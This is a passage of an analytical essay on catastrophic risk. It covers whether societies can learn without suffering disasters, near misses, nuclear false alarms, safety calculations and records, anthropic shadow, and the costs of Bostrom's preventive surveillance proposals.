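Scientists are the next candidates for the role of mentor. Teller's colleagues acted much like one when they calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But when a weapon is really new, scientists are still learning about it themselves. The designers of the Bikini bomb were experts too, and they were wrong about how its lithium would behave. The theorems guarantee only that the learner will do nearly as well as its mentor, so a society that relies on scientists is exposed to their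 mistakes.

Long practice could also serve as a guide. Taleb and colleagues trust what has survived a long time more than what someone has just designed. This is useful to a society deciding whether to build something new, since it can always decline, but much less useful once an enemy has built it.

The learner also has to recognize when a case is unfamiliar, and attackers can make a new kind of attack look familiar. The hijackings of 11 September 2001 resembled earlier ones in every obvious respect except what the hijackers wanted, so the old lesson, to negotiate, was wrong. Plaut and colleagues recognize a milder form of this problem. If cancer risk jumps at exactly 3 millimeters, spots just above and below that size are not really similar, and a good description has to reflect that. In their model the learner also gets its answer before it has to act, but attackers don't wait for defenders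 to find the answer.

Plaut and colleagues think that any dangerous use of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If there isn't one, they suggest that "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether". Their results therefore make the argument depend mostly on step 3. A society can learn without suffering the disaster if it has a reliable guide and can transfer lessons between similar cases, but otherwise it has to guess which actions lead to disaster.

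### Objections to the first three steps

The main reason to doubt step 1 is that no attack has come close to doing unrecoverable harm. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin killed nobody. Rodriguez's estimates suggest that even a catastrophe that killed most people would probably not cause extinction. Taleb and colleagues reply that past survival proves nothing about the risk of ruin, because the evidence would arrive too late to use.

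Their reply weakens the objection but gives no reason to believe step 1. The same reply would also protect the claim that practically anything might end the world. Evidence about diseases supports step 1 better. Smallpox spread between people for centuries and killed about three in ten of those it infected. Bostrom describes an Australian experiment that aimed to make a contraceptive virus for mice but accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The result may not carry over to people, but it shows that a small change can make a virus deadlier and a vaccine less effective.

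Evolution also works against germs that kill their hosts before spreading, as Taleb and colleagues note. But this takes time, so it offers little protection against a newly made germ. Step 1 is therefore plausible but unproven, and it is easier to defend if "unrecoverable" includes a collapse that takes thousands of years to reverse.

Step 2, that learning from an error requires surviving it, treats a catastrophe as a single event that is over before anyone can respond. Burton objects to this way of thinking in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*. Drawing on Alfred North Whitehead, a philosopher who held that the world consists of processes, he argues that catastrophes develop over time and that people should look for places to intervene. The passengers on Flight 93 learned from an attack that was still under way. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes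 Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorized a vaccine that December.

This objection answers step 2 only for harms that unfold more slowly than defenders can learn. In those cases, defenders have a second chance after the attack begins, which step 2 doesn't account for. But some harms could unfold faster. Starting from one case, a disease whose cases doubled every week would reach 8 billion people in 33 weeks, several months before a vaccine developed as fast as the one for Covid-19 would be ready. Real epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect, and people can slow them further by staying apart.

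Step 3 is the most open to dispute, because people learn from many things besides disasters. Burton describes the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's observation that people and animals learn how to learn. They form habits that solve whole classes of problems, so they don't have to make every mistake separately. People also learn from theory. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that societies have tended to manage risks better when they understood what causes the harm, even if the technology was new. Bostrom himself mentions that small meteors help scientists estimate the danger from large ones.

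He adds that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. Small versions can also be misleading. Taleb and colleagues give the example of a coffee cup that survives countless small earthquakes and then shatters in a large one. The small ones did not wear it down or show how strong a shock would break it. Societies may also fail to act on what they know, if Wiener is right that governments wait for a crisis.

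Experiments, models and near misses can replace experience much better for some dangers than for others. Astronomers can find a large asteroid decades before it arrives and calculate its path. Nobody can do anything similar for a germ that does not exist yet. Step 3 is therefore false for some dangers and may be true for others, so people have to make the argument separately for each danger.

### Would a tiny chance of vast harm justify anything?

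Step 4 is that defenders must stop the first attack, but it is unclear how strong this "must" is. Taleb and colleagues interpret it very strongly. They argue that the harm of ruin is infinite because it lasts forever, so any chance of ruin, however small, outweighs every finite benefit.

This resembles the argument of the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal that even a small chance of eternal bliss makes it worth trying to believe in God. Philosophers have long objected that such reasoning gives no reason to choose one action over another. Rendall quotes Alan Hájek's example of a man who ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger. The man still has some chance of ending up a believer, and any chance of an infinite reward is worth an infinite amount, so eating the hamburger is as good a bet as praying.

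Infinite losses cause the same problem. Rendall takes an example from the philosopher Neil Manson, in which cutting carbon emissions sets off a depression, brings militarists to power and ends in nuclear war. That is very unlikely, but so are many of the disasters that people want to prevent. If ruin is infinitely bad, cutting emissions and not cutting them both have an infinitely bad expected result, which leaves no basis for choosing between them. Likewise, closing a laboratory might prevent a plague but might also stop research that would have cured one.

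Rendall's solution is to treat the loss as enormous but finite, which he thinks is also what Weitzman, the economist behind the Dismal Theorem, had in mind. Caution can then still be worthwhile when disaster is unlikely. Suppose one adviser puts the yearly chance of your house burning down at 1 in 10,000, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. You think the first has a 60 per cent chance of being right and the second has a 40 per cent chance. The combined chance of a fire is 0.046 per cent a year. If a payout after a fire would be worth $500,000 to you, insurance is worth about $230 a year. At $200 it is worth buying, even though you think the more optimistic adviser is probably right.

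Even when the possible loss is finite, it can be hard to decide whether a risk is worth taking. Rendall thinks that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, was right to take seriously even a chance of about three in a million that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that chance meant about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the Second World War was causing every day. If only those deaths mattered, and the bomb had been sure to shorten the war by a day, the test would have been worth the risk.

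Counting possible future people could reverse that answer, but it also brings back much of the original problem. If a trillion people could live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth a thousand lives, and nobody can estimate a chance that small. Rendall discusses whether television broadcasts might attract hostile aliens, a question he admits seems absurd but refuses to dismiss out of hand. Nordhaus worries that people who think this way could justify preventive wars against countries that might become dangerous in the distant future.

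Rendall would limit extreme caution to a few dangers whose mechanism is well understood and where there is good reason to think that acting is safer than not acting. He puts climate change and nuclear war in this group and thinks that preventive wars usually fail the second test. This limit is sensible, though it relies on judgment. Wiener gives another reason for a limit. People can imagine more disasters as they consider less likely ones, so a government that tried to prevent them all would soon have no resources left for the likelier ones.

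Step 4 is therefore reasonable in a weaker form. Defenders should be willing to give up a great deal to stop the first attack when they can explain how it would do unrecoverable harm and show that their measures would lower the total risk. There is no formula for the most they should give up.

### Why preventive control needs its own defense

If the first four steps are true of some pathogen, step 5 is a very weak claim when taken literally, because any measure meant to stop every attack in advance counts as preventive control. In political debates, people usually mean something more specific, such as monitoring everyone's communications, licensing laboratories or banning certain research. The first four steps concern the need for prevention and provide no evidence about whether any of these measures would stop the first attack.

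The argument also has a gap between steps 3 and 4. A society must prevent unrecoverable harm, but an attack can succeed without causing it. Suppose that one group a year tries to release a deadly pathogen. The police stop 99 per cent of the attempts, and health officials contain 90 per cent of the resulting outbreaks. In 90 per cent of the remaining cases, society can still rebuild and correct what failed. The yearly chance of unrecoverable harm is then 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000, which gives a 99 per cent chance of avoiding it for a century. If the police were the only defense, they would have to stop 9,999 attempts out of 10,000 to make society equally safe.

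The calculation assumes that each defense works as well against attacks that got past the earlier defenses as it does against any others. That may be too optimistic, since a group skilled enough to avoid the police might also be able to design a germ that resists vaccines. Even so, a defender who wants to rely on control alone has to explain why the other defenses would fail.

Jonas's rule and the rule from Taleb and colleagues do not fill this gap, because both are mainly about what people should refrain from doing. A company that wants to sell a new crop can wait until it has proved the crop safe, but a terrorist doesn't ask for permission before attacking. To stop him, a government has to control other people, including many who have done nothing wrong, and that control needs a separate justification.

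Wiener gives part of the argument for prevention in his slides, where he notes that the threat of consequences may be too weak when a disaster could wipe out the institutions involved. Punishment, like learning, requires institutions that survive the attack, so threatening it may do little to deter people who expect to destroy the courts and police. This is a good reason not to rely on punishment alone, but it doesn't show that any particular kind of surveillance would work.

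Jonas's rule may even count against the most extreme measures. Rendall notes that Jonas forbade gambling with either the existence or the essence of humanity. Someone who thinks freedom is part of that essence could use the rule to reject a worldwide police state, even one that made extinction less likely. Wiener similarly warns that preventing one catastrophe can increase the risk of another, and in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* recommends looking for measures that reduce several risks at once and for rules that can change as regulators learn. Better ventilation in public buildings would help against ordinary flu as well as an engineered plague, and people could switch it off if it proved a waste of money. The argument against learning by trial and error would also apply to a worldwide system of control that nobody could later dismantle, because it would be untried and its effects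 irreversible.

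## What can be learned without suffering the disaster

The case for an untried and irreversible system of control is weaker if people can learn about a disaster without going through it. They can study rare events closely, examine lucky escapes and smaller disasters, calculate what would happen, or run tests. These methods have all exposed dangers that nobody had suspected, but using them to show that a danger is small enough to accept is much harder.

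### Learning from one case or none

An army may not have fought for decades, and most nuclear power companies have never had a meltdown, but both need to know how they would cope. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two strategies for such organizations. They can experience a rare event more richly, by collecting more details and interpretations of it, or they can simulate experience they lack.

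After a single plane crash, investigators can use flight recorders to reconstruct the small events that led to it, including decisions that would have been harmless on another day, and an airline can correct each of them. But explaining one crash in detail does not show how often the same chain of events will recur.

Simulations have a different weakness. They contain only what their writers thought of. In October 2016, about 950 people from British government bodies and local services spent three days acting out an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. They concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. But the exercise began after the imaginary disease had spread widely, so nobody practiced stopping it at the start. In 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in its first report that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

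March and colleagues also ask how reliable and valid such lessons are. They call a lesson reliable if people in the organization come to share it, and valid if it helps them predict or control what happens. The American practice of negotiating with hijackers was highly reliable, but on 11 September 2001 it was no longer valid.

### Lucky escapes

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. All seven crew members died. Foam debris had regularly struck shuttles on earlier missions, and they had come home safely. According to a summary in *Management Insights* (2008) by the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, NASA's engineers and managers seem to have seen less danger in the foam after each successful mission, though Dillon and Tinsley think those missions were near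 misses.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this explanation with experiments in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. In the first, students and NASA employees and contractors rated the manager of a space project. The manager's decisions led to success in one version, a lucky escape in another and failure in a third. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both more favorably than the one who failed.

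In a second set of studies, participants decided how to operate a rover on Mars, where driving could damage its wheels. In one of these studies, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data about failures but gave only one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

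Becoming bolder after a near miss is sometimes reasonable. If nobody knows how often foam breaks a shuttle's wing, each harmless strike is some evidence that it seldom does. But it is a mistake to feel safer without any reason to think the odds have changed.

How people see a near miss also affects how they respond to later risks. Bruce Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes a later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin on hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Visible damage seems to encourage the second view. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that people who heard about a harmless near miss with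 a hurricane were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard nothing. Those who heard about a near miss with obvious bad consequences did not become less careful.

These were mostly decisions about imaginary hazards, and real organizations sometimes do better. Peter Madsen, who studied the coal mines, analyzed data from American airlines for 1990 to 2007 with Dillon and Tinsley. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, the airlines learned from near misses, but only from recognized types that had already caused accidents. This seriously limits how far near misses can replace disasters, because the airlines needed a disaster first to know which near misses to take seriously.

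In March 2000, a Southwest Airlines plane landed too steeply and too fast at Burbank, California, crashed through a metal fence and stopped near a gas station. Pilots had made similar approaches before without trouble.

Even a precise count of near misses can be hard to interpret. In one month, aircraft at Memphis came within three seconds of a possible collision on the ground 5 times in 16,433 encounters, or about once in 3,300. At John F. Kennedy airport in New York it happened 8 times in 148,883, or about once in 18,600. Memphis may have been more dangerous, or its pilots and controllers may have been better at handling aircraft close together. March and colleagues noticed the same ambiguity when a pilot avoids a collision, which is evidence both that the danger exists and that pilots can deal with it.

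### What the nuclear commands failed to learn

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of learning from near misses, since the full disaster might leave nobody to learn from it. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used declassified records to examine how the American military handled accidents and false alarms.

One false alarm came on the morning of 28 October 1962, as the Cuban missile crisis was ending. Radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told the headquarters of NORAD, the North American air defense command, that a missile from Cuba would strike near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. NORAD alerted its forces, but 9:02 passed without an explosion. The operators then worked out that a satellite had come over the horizon while someone was running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba, and that they had taken the satellite for the simulated missile. Other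 radars that should have checked the report were not working. The office that normally told Moorestown when to expect satellites had been busy with other work because of the crisis.

A similar confusion occurred on 9 November 1979, when data from a simulated attack got into NORAD's live computers and its screens showed a massive Soviet strike. Fighters took off before officers had confirmed from satellites and radars that no missiles were coming. The Air Force then built a separate facility for testing software, but in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms.

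Sagan had expected to find that well-run organizations can make dangerous systems very safe by using backups and learning from their mistakes. His evidence persuaded him that the sociologist Charles Perrow was closer to the truth. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have parts interacting in complicated ways and that leave little time to correct a mistake. Sagan also found that commanders had reasons to present a false alarm as proof that the system worked, or to blame it on a junior operator.

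The commanders had a point, since in both 1962 and 1979 officers looked for confirmation, found none and did not retaliate. People can also interpret accidents with the weapons themselves in two ways. In 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb parachuted into a tree, and the other ended up under almost 20 feet of mud. According to the journalist Dan Drollette, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Pentagon officials in 1963 that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. An optimist could answer that the bombs had safety devices to prevent such an explosion.

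Secrecy makes it harder to settle such disagreements. The American military has long counted no more than 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons, a figure the journalist Eric Schlosser calls inaccurate and incomplete in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023). Chatham House, a research institute in London, finds that secrecy about such incidents hinders both accountability and learning. As a contrasting example, it cites the Air Force, which changed its procedures and began putting placards on nuclear weapons in storage after reports in 2007 that it had mishandled six nuclear warheads.

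Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. This does not mean that most near misses lead to disasters, and investigators who start from a disaster can nearly always find some earlier sign of trouble. To know how much a near miss raises the risk, they would also need to count the near misses that did not lead to disasters.

### Smaller disasters as warnings

A warning shot is harder to ignore than a near miss because people suffer. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, governments could protect their cities only by extraordinary measures, such as confiscating all glass. Bostrom expects them to find the political will only after a few cities have been destroyed.

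The response to Covid-19 gives his prediction some support. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, roughly a hundred times the toll at Hiroshima. By April 2020 governments had ordered or advised about half of the world's people to stay at home, which few would have thought possible months earlier.

But governments were much less willing to spend money and give up freedom of action to prevent the next pandemic. In 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress provided only a small part of it. Countries took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty. When they adopted it in May 2025, they left the rules on sharing germ samples and the vaccines made from them for later talks.

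A ruined city might have a more lasting effect than Covid-19, which had no acknowledged attacker and whose origin scientists still dispute. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed far fewer people, but they were clearly deliberate and could happen again at any time, and they led to decades of costly security measures. Bostrom's prediction is therefore more plausible for bombs than for diseases. But governments that are willing to act may still choose measures that don't work, and in his "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario the first attack could kill billions.

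A smaller disaster is most useful as a warning when it works in the same way as the larger one. The Bikini test of 1954 was a good warning about fallout because a nuclear war would spread fallout by the same process, in much larger amounts. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003, was a more mixed warning. People with SARS were most infectious when they were clearly ill, so hospitals could end the outbreak by isolating patients. Covid-19 is caused by a related virus, but people can pass it on before they feel sick.

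After SARS hit Taiwan hard, it prepared for future epidemics with border checks, stocks of masks and a central command. In 2020, it recorded only seven deaths from Covid-19 in a population of more than 23 million. Being an island helped, but so did its direct experience of SARS, which most countries lacked.

A failed attack can also give false reassurance. Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax killed nobody in 1993 largely because the cult had grown a nearly harmless strain used in animal vaccines. We can learn little from this about what a group with a more dangerous strain could do. People also disagree about whether accidents with AI systems are a useful warning.

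### Calculating the danger

Some dangers have no smaller version to study, so people have to rely on theory. In 1942, scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released might heat the surrounding air enough for the reaction to spread, but only if the reaction produced energy faster than the hot gas lost it as radiation.

In 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosion (the Trinity test), Konopinski, Marvin and Teller reported that heated air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature, even on pessimistic assumptions. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains, and no bomb then planned could heat the air that much. They still wanted further work on the question because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental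 basis.

The designers of Castle Bravo, the 1954 nuclear test at Bikini, estimated its yield at 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. They had discounted lithium-7, but fast neutrons split it, producing more neutrons and tritium, a fuel for fusion. Their range did not account for this reaction because it covered only errors in the reactions they had included.

Castle Bravo's yield was 2.5 times what scientists had predicted. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that they made their mistake in this calculation and not in the one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The two calculations are not directly comparable, but a factor of 2.5 is more than the narrowest safety margin in the 1946 report on atmospheric ignition.

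Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg drew a general lesson in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A safety argument gives the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound, but people also need to allow for the chance that it is not:

Total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand arguments of this kind contains a serious flaw. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when the argument is flawed, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the report's figure. A more precise calculation would hardly help, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

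The weak point in this reasoning is the estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, which is often little more than a guess. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, and most things that people have never proved safe do not destroy the world. A second argument that would fail for different reasons can also help. When some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, physicists offered theoretical arguments and also pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions on Earth for billions of years. If each of two arguments has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

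Careful calculation also takes time. Bostrom imagines that scientists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. The leaders of the American bomb project would presumably have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

### Testing before use

Engineers can sometimes attack a design before anyone depends on it. Computers use digital signatures to check who sent a message or issued a program. HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work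 took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of steps an attacker needs to break it. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

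Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery harmed no users. Codes are unusually well suited to this kind of testing because a researcher can carry out the same attack a criminal would, using keys that protect nothing. A researcher cannot safely release a new germ to find out whether it could cause a pandemic, and even making it for laboratory tests creates something that could escape.

Tests can also miss a danger because conditions change afterwards. In 1954, more than 400,000 American children received polio vaccine in a trial. A year later, vaccine made by Cutter paralyzed some recipients. The trial could not have revealed the problem with Cutter's vaccine because other companies had made the trial doses.

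### How long a clean record has to be

HAWK's two years without a known flaw turned out to be poor evidence of safety. Statisticians can calculate how much reassurance a clean record gives, at least when the risk stays the same. If each trial has a chance p of disaster, the chance of a clean record over n trials is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, statisticians reject any p that makes this chance less than 5 per cent, which gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n.

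A society would need about 30,000 years without ruin to confirm that its yearly risk of ruin is below 1 in 10,000, the level that gives a 99 per cent chance of surviving a century. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. By the same standard, that record rules out only yearly risks above about 3.6 per cent. At that risk, the chance of another century without nuclear use in war would be about 1 in 40. The true risk may be far lower, but we cannot establish that from the record alone.

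People can learn about small, separate hazards faster by watching many cases at once. A thousand similar machines observed for 30 years provide 30,000 machine-years of experience. This method doesn't work for global catastrophes, because there is only one world to observe.

Software engineers faced the same problem with computers that fly airliners. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered a requirement of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show that software met this requirement, by the 3/n rule, engineers would have to test it for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. Even with a thousand computers running at once, the test would last about 342 years.

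Littlewood and Strigini also showed that someone who starts with almost no opinion about the software, and then sees it run for t hours without a failure, should give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours without one. Anyone who is confident of a billion safe hours after a test of a few thousand must have had strong reasons for confidence before the test began. Good design methods and mathematical proofs can supply some of those reasons, but a proof covers only the requirements that someone thought to write down.

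Near misses can add information if a disaster requires several failures in a row. Suppose that false alarms of a nuclear attack occur twice a year, that one in 20 gets past the first check, and that one in 50 of those gets past the last. A false alarm would then lead to war about once in 500 years. Fifty years of records would include around 100 alarms, which is enough for a rough estimate of how well the first check works. But only about five would reach the last check, too few to show whether it fails one time in 50 or one time in 5. The 500-year estimate would be too optimistic if one fault could defeat both checks.

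### What survivors cannot see

A clean record is an even less reliable guide to risk when the disaster would have killed everyone who could have recorded it. Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a civilization. Half of the civilizations cannot suffer a catastrophe that would destroy them. Among the other 500, such catastrophes destroy half of the remaining civilizations each century. After three centuries, all 500 safe civilizations and about 62 of the endangered ones are left. Historians on every surviving planet find in their archives that no such catastrophe has ever happened there.

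Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. They argued that people will underestimate the rate of some disasters if they rely on the past, because a disaster that would have prevented them from existing cannot appear in their history.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that this causes a bias like ordinary survivorship bias. The imaginary planets help explain why someone might agree with him. Half of the civilizations were safe at the start, but three centuries later about 89 per cent of the survivors are. A surviving civilization that knows the setup but not its own type should therefore be more confident than before that it is safe. The philosopher John Leslie gave the example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner could not have observed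 his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

Survival therefore seems to be some evidence of safety. But the 3/n rule still applies, so a short record is weak evidence whichever side is right. Half of the 62 endangered civilizations will also be gone in a century, even though they have exactly the same evidence as the safe ones.

A very long record of survival can put a useful upper limit on estimates of natural risk. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed to argue that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If the risk were higher, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long. This method doesn't work for a newly invented weapon, because humanity has no long record of surviving it.

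Researchers can also look for evidence that does not depend on their own survival. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Bostrom considered cosmic disasters that might destroy planets at random. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early in the universe's history, because few later planets would last long enough to produce any. Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that the risk of such a disaster is less than about one in a billion a year.

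### How success invites more risk

A clean record can also encourage people to keep taking a risk until it goes wrong. *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk* (Pitsuwan, 2022) models successive generations that each choose between a safe technology and a risky one. The risky technology benefits the generation that uses it, but nobody knows whether it is harmless or dangerous. If it is dangerous, each use has the same chance of causing a catastrophe that harms everyone alive at the time.

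Let p be the probability people assign to the technology being dangerous, and λ the chance that each use of a dangerous technology causes a catastrophe. After a use without a catastrophe, p falls to p(1 − λ)/(1 − pλ). If p starts at 20 per cent and λ is also 20 per cent, p is about 8 per cent after five uses without a catastrophe and less than 3 per cent after ten. A dangerous technology has an 11 per cent chance of causing no catastrophe in ten uses. If that happened, people would be 97 per cent sure that it was harmless, yet the next use would still have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

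In the equilibria that Pitsuwan finds, a generation uses the technology if p is below some threshold. Since each use without a catastrophe lowers p, a society that starts using the technology continues until a catastrophe happens. A generation that foresees this can become more careful, because its own success would encourage the next generation to use the technology while the earlier one is still alive to suffer the results. But a generation that expects the next one to use the technology anyway may decide to use it first and get the benefits.

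Pitsuwan compares these choices with those of a planner who cares about all generations. The table applies the model's formulas to one case. The benefit equals 8 per cent of the harm a catastrophe does to a generation in one period, λ is 20 per cent, and everyone gives the next period half the weight of the present one. The generations' thresholds are ranges because the model has many equilibria.

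| Damage from a catastrophe | Generations go ahead if p is below | Planner goes ahead if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts one period | 35–44% | 23% |
| Permanent | 23–29% | 12% |

If p starts at 20 per cent, the generations use the technology whether the damage is temporary or permanent, but the planner uses it only if the damage is temporary. The generations are more careful when the damage is permanent, but not careful enough. The model describes a society's own experiments, so it fits a risky line of research better than an attack by terrorists, who may not care about the damage.

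The planner's patience also has opposite effects in the two cases. If the damage were temporary, a planner who gave the future almost as much weight as the present would try the technology even if it was very probably dangerous, because all later generations would benefit from the knowledge. If the damage were permanent, the same planner would try it only if p was below about 4 per cent.

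## Preventive control, its costs and its own permanent errors

A planner who fears permanent damage can leave a risky technology alone, but that protects nobody unless everyone else leaves it alone too. Before turning to surveillance, Bostrom considers gentler ways to ensure this, such as secrecy. In his "easy nukes" scenario, the American government might close every university physics department without saying why. The physicists would speculate until some of them guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. If 100 research groups knew the secret and each had a 5 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that it stayed secret would be less than 1 per cent.

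Persuading would-be attackers not to attack would also achieve little unless it worked on nearly all of them. Suppose 8,200 people are willing to attack, and nobody knows how many attacks it would take to devastate civilization. It might take one, if each attacker could release a plague, or 10,000, if each had a Hiroshima-sized bomb. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of that range, halving the number of willing people makes a difference only if the number needed is between 4,100 and 8,200. The chance of that is about 8 per cent. Bostrom reasons the same way and puts the gain at 5 or 10 per cent.

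### What it would take to stop everyone

Bostrom concludes that only preventive policing and global governance would give general protection. Preventive policing would let a state intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, including people whom no punishment deters. Global governance would stop governments from committing such acts and would make every country police its own population. Some dangers require both, because a pathogen prepared in one country can kill people in all the others. Bostrom compares a country that refused to watch its citizens, out of respect for their privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. He adds that, for the purposes of his argument, a single dominant superpower could impose the necessary measures, by legitimate means or not.

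Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with the "High-tech Panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century prison design that let a guard watch any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that transmit constantly. Software interprets the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate parts of the body, and other monitors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name as a reminder of the ways people could use such a system. In another version, 100 randomly chosen citizens see each suspicious clip with the identities hidden, and the authorities get the full recording only if at least ten vote to investigate.

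Bostrom calculates that if the cost of this surveillance system fell to about $140 per person a year, the whole world could have it for less than 1 per cent of its output. The $140 is the price at which the system would become affordable, not an estimate of its current cost. For 8.2 billion people, it comes to about $1.15 trillion a year, roughly 1 per cent of current world output. Bostrom thinks the system might save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. But the officers' wages could strain the budget. If the software sent officers just one minute of footage from each person's day, about 17 million of them would have to work eight hours every day to watch it.

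The system would also work only if preparations for an attack took long enough for the police to arrive and looked different from innocent activity. A microbiologist who grows a dangerous virus to test a vaccine makes much the same movements as one who grows it as a weapon.

Bostrom does not recommend building any of this. He argues that the possibility of a devastating invention is a reason for such powers, and a stronger one the more likely the invention is. He declines to judge whether it outweighs the objections, which he mostly leaves aside because they are well known. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as better tracking of dangerous materials and better arrangements for whistleblowers in laboratories.

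### Years to build, days to react

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build such an intrusive system after a specific danger appeared. He imagines that a leading laboratory published an article last week, and that a blogger is now explaining how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. The authorities might have only hours or days to react, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. They might have no time at all if explaining the danger in public would teach people how to cause it.

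International agreement could take even longer. Both superpowers accepted throughout the Cold War that nuclear weapons might annihilate them. Bostrom estimates that the world spent well over $10 trillion on these weapons, and decades of negotiation achieved only limited disarmament. He thinks it would be rash to count on governments to cooperate quickly against the next such danger.

The timing argument is convincing for a danger that arrives without notice and that surveillance could stop. Other dangers leave more time. Scientists have warned about mirror bacteria 10 to 30 years before they expect anyone can make them, which might be long enough to agree on controls limited to that kind of research. Even if a recipe spreads around the world in a day, its readers may need months to follow it.

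One compromise is to build the system in advance but leave most of it switched off. Like keeping the forest in the earlier example, this preserves a choice that might turn out to be valuable. But a country that has built such a system may never be able to get rid of it. Bostrom quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that police activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rules for many years, but the cameras would still be hard to remove. A later government could use them against the public, a risk Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

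He suggests reducing the danger by requiring several independent groups to give permission before the system can operate. Suppose there are five groups, each with a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an abuse. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is 1 in 100,000. But the same rule makes the system less useful in an emergency. If each group has a 95 per cent chance of approving a justified request in time, all five do so only 77 per cent of the time. The groups may also not be independent, since a panic that sways one will probably sway the others.

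Bostrom's best argument for acting early is that a careful project, started in calm times, might forestall a worse one that frightened leaders would start in a crisis. He acknowledges that the project might instead lead other countries to copy the system without its safeguards. Some flaws might also appear only after a period of normal use, so a system kept switched off might get its first real test in the emergency it was built for.

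### A hundred innocent people for every plotter

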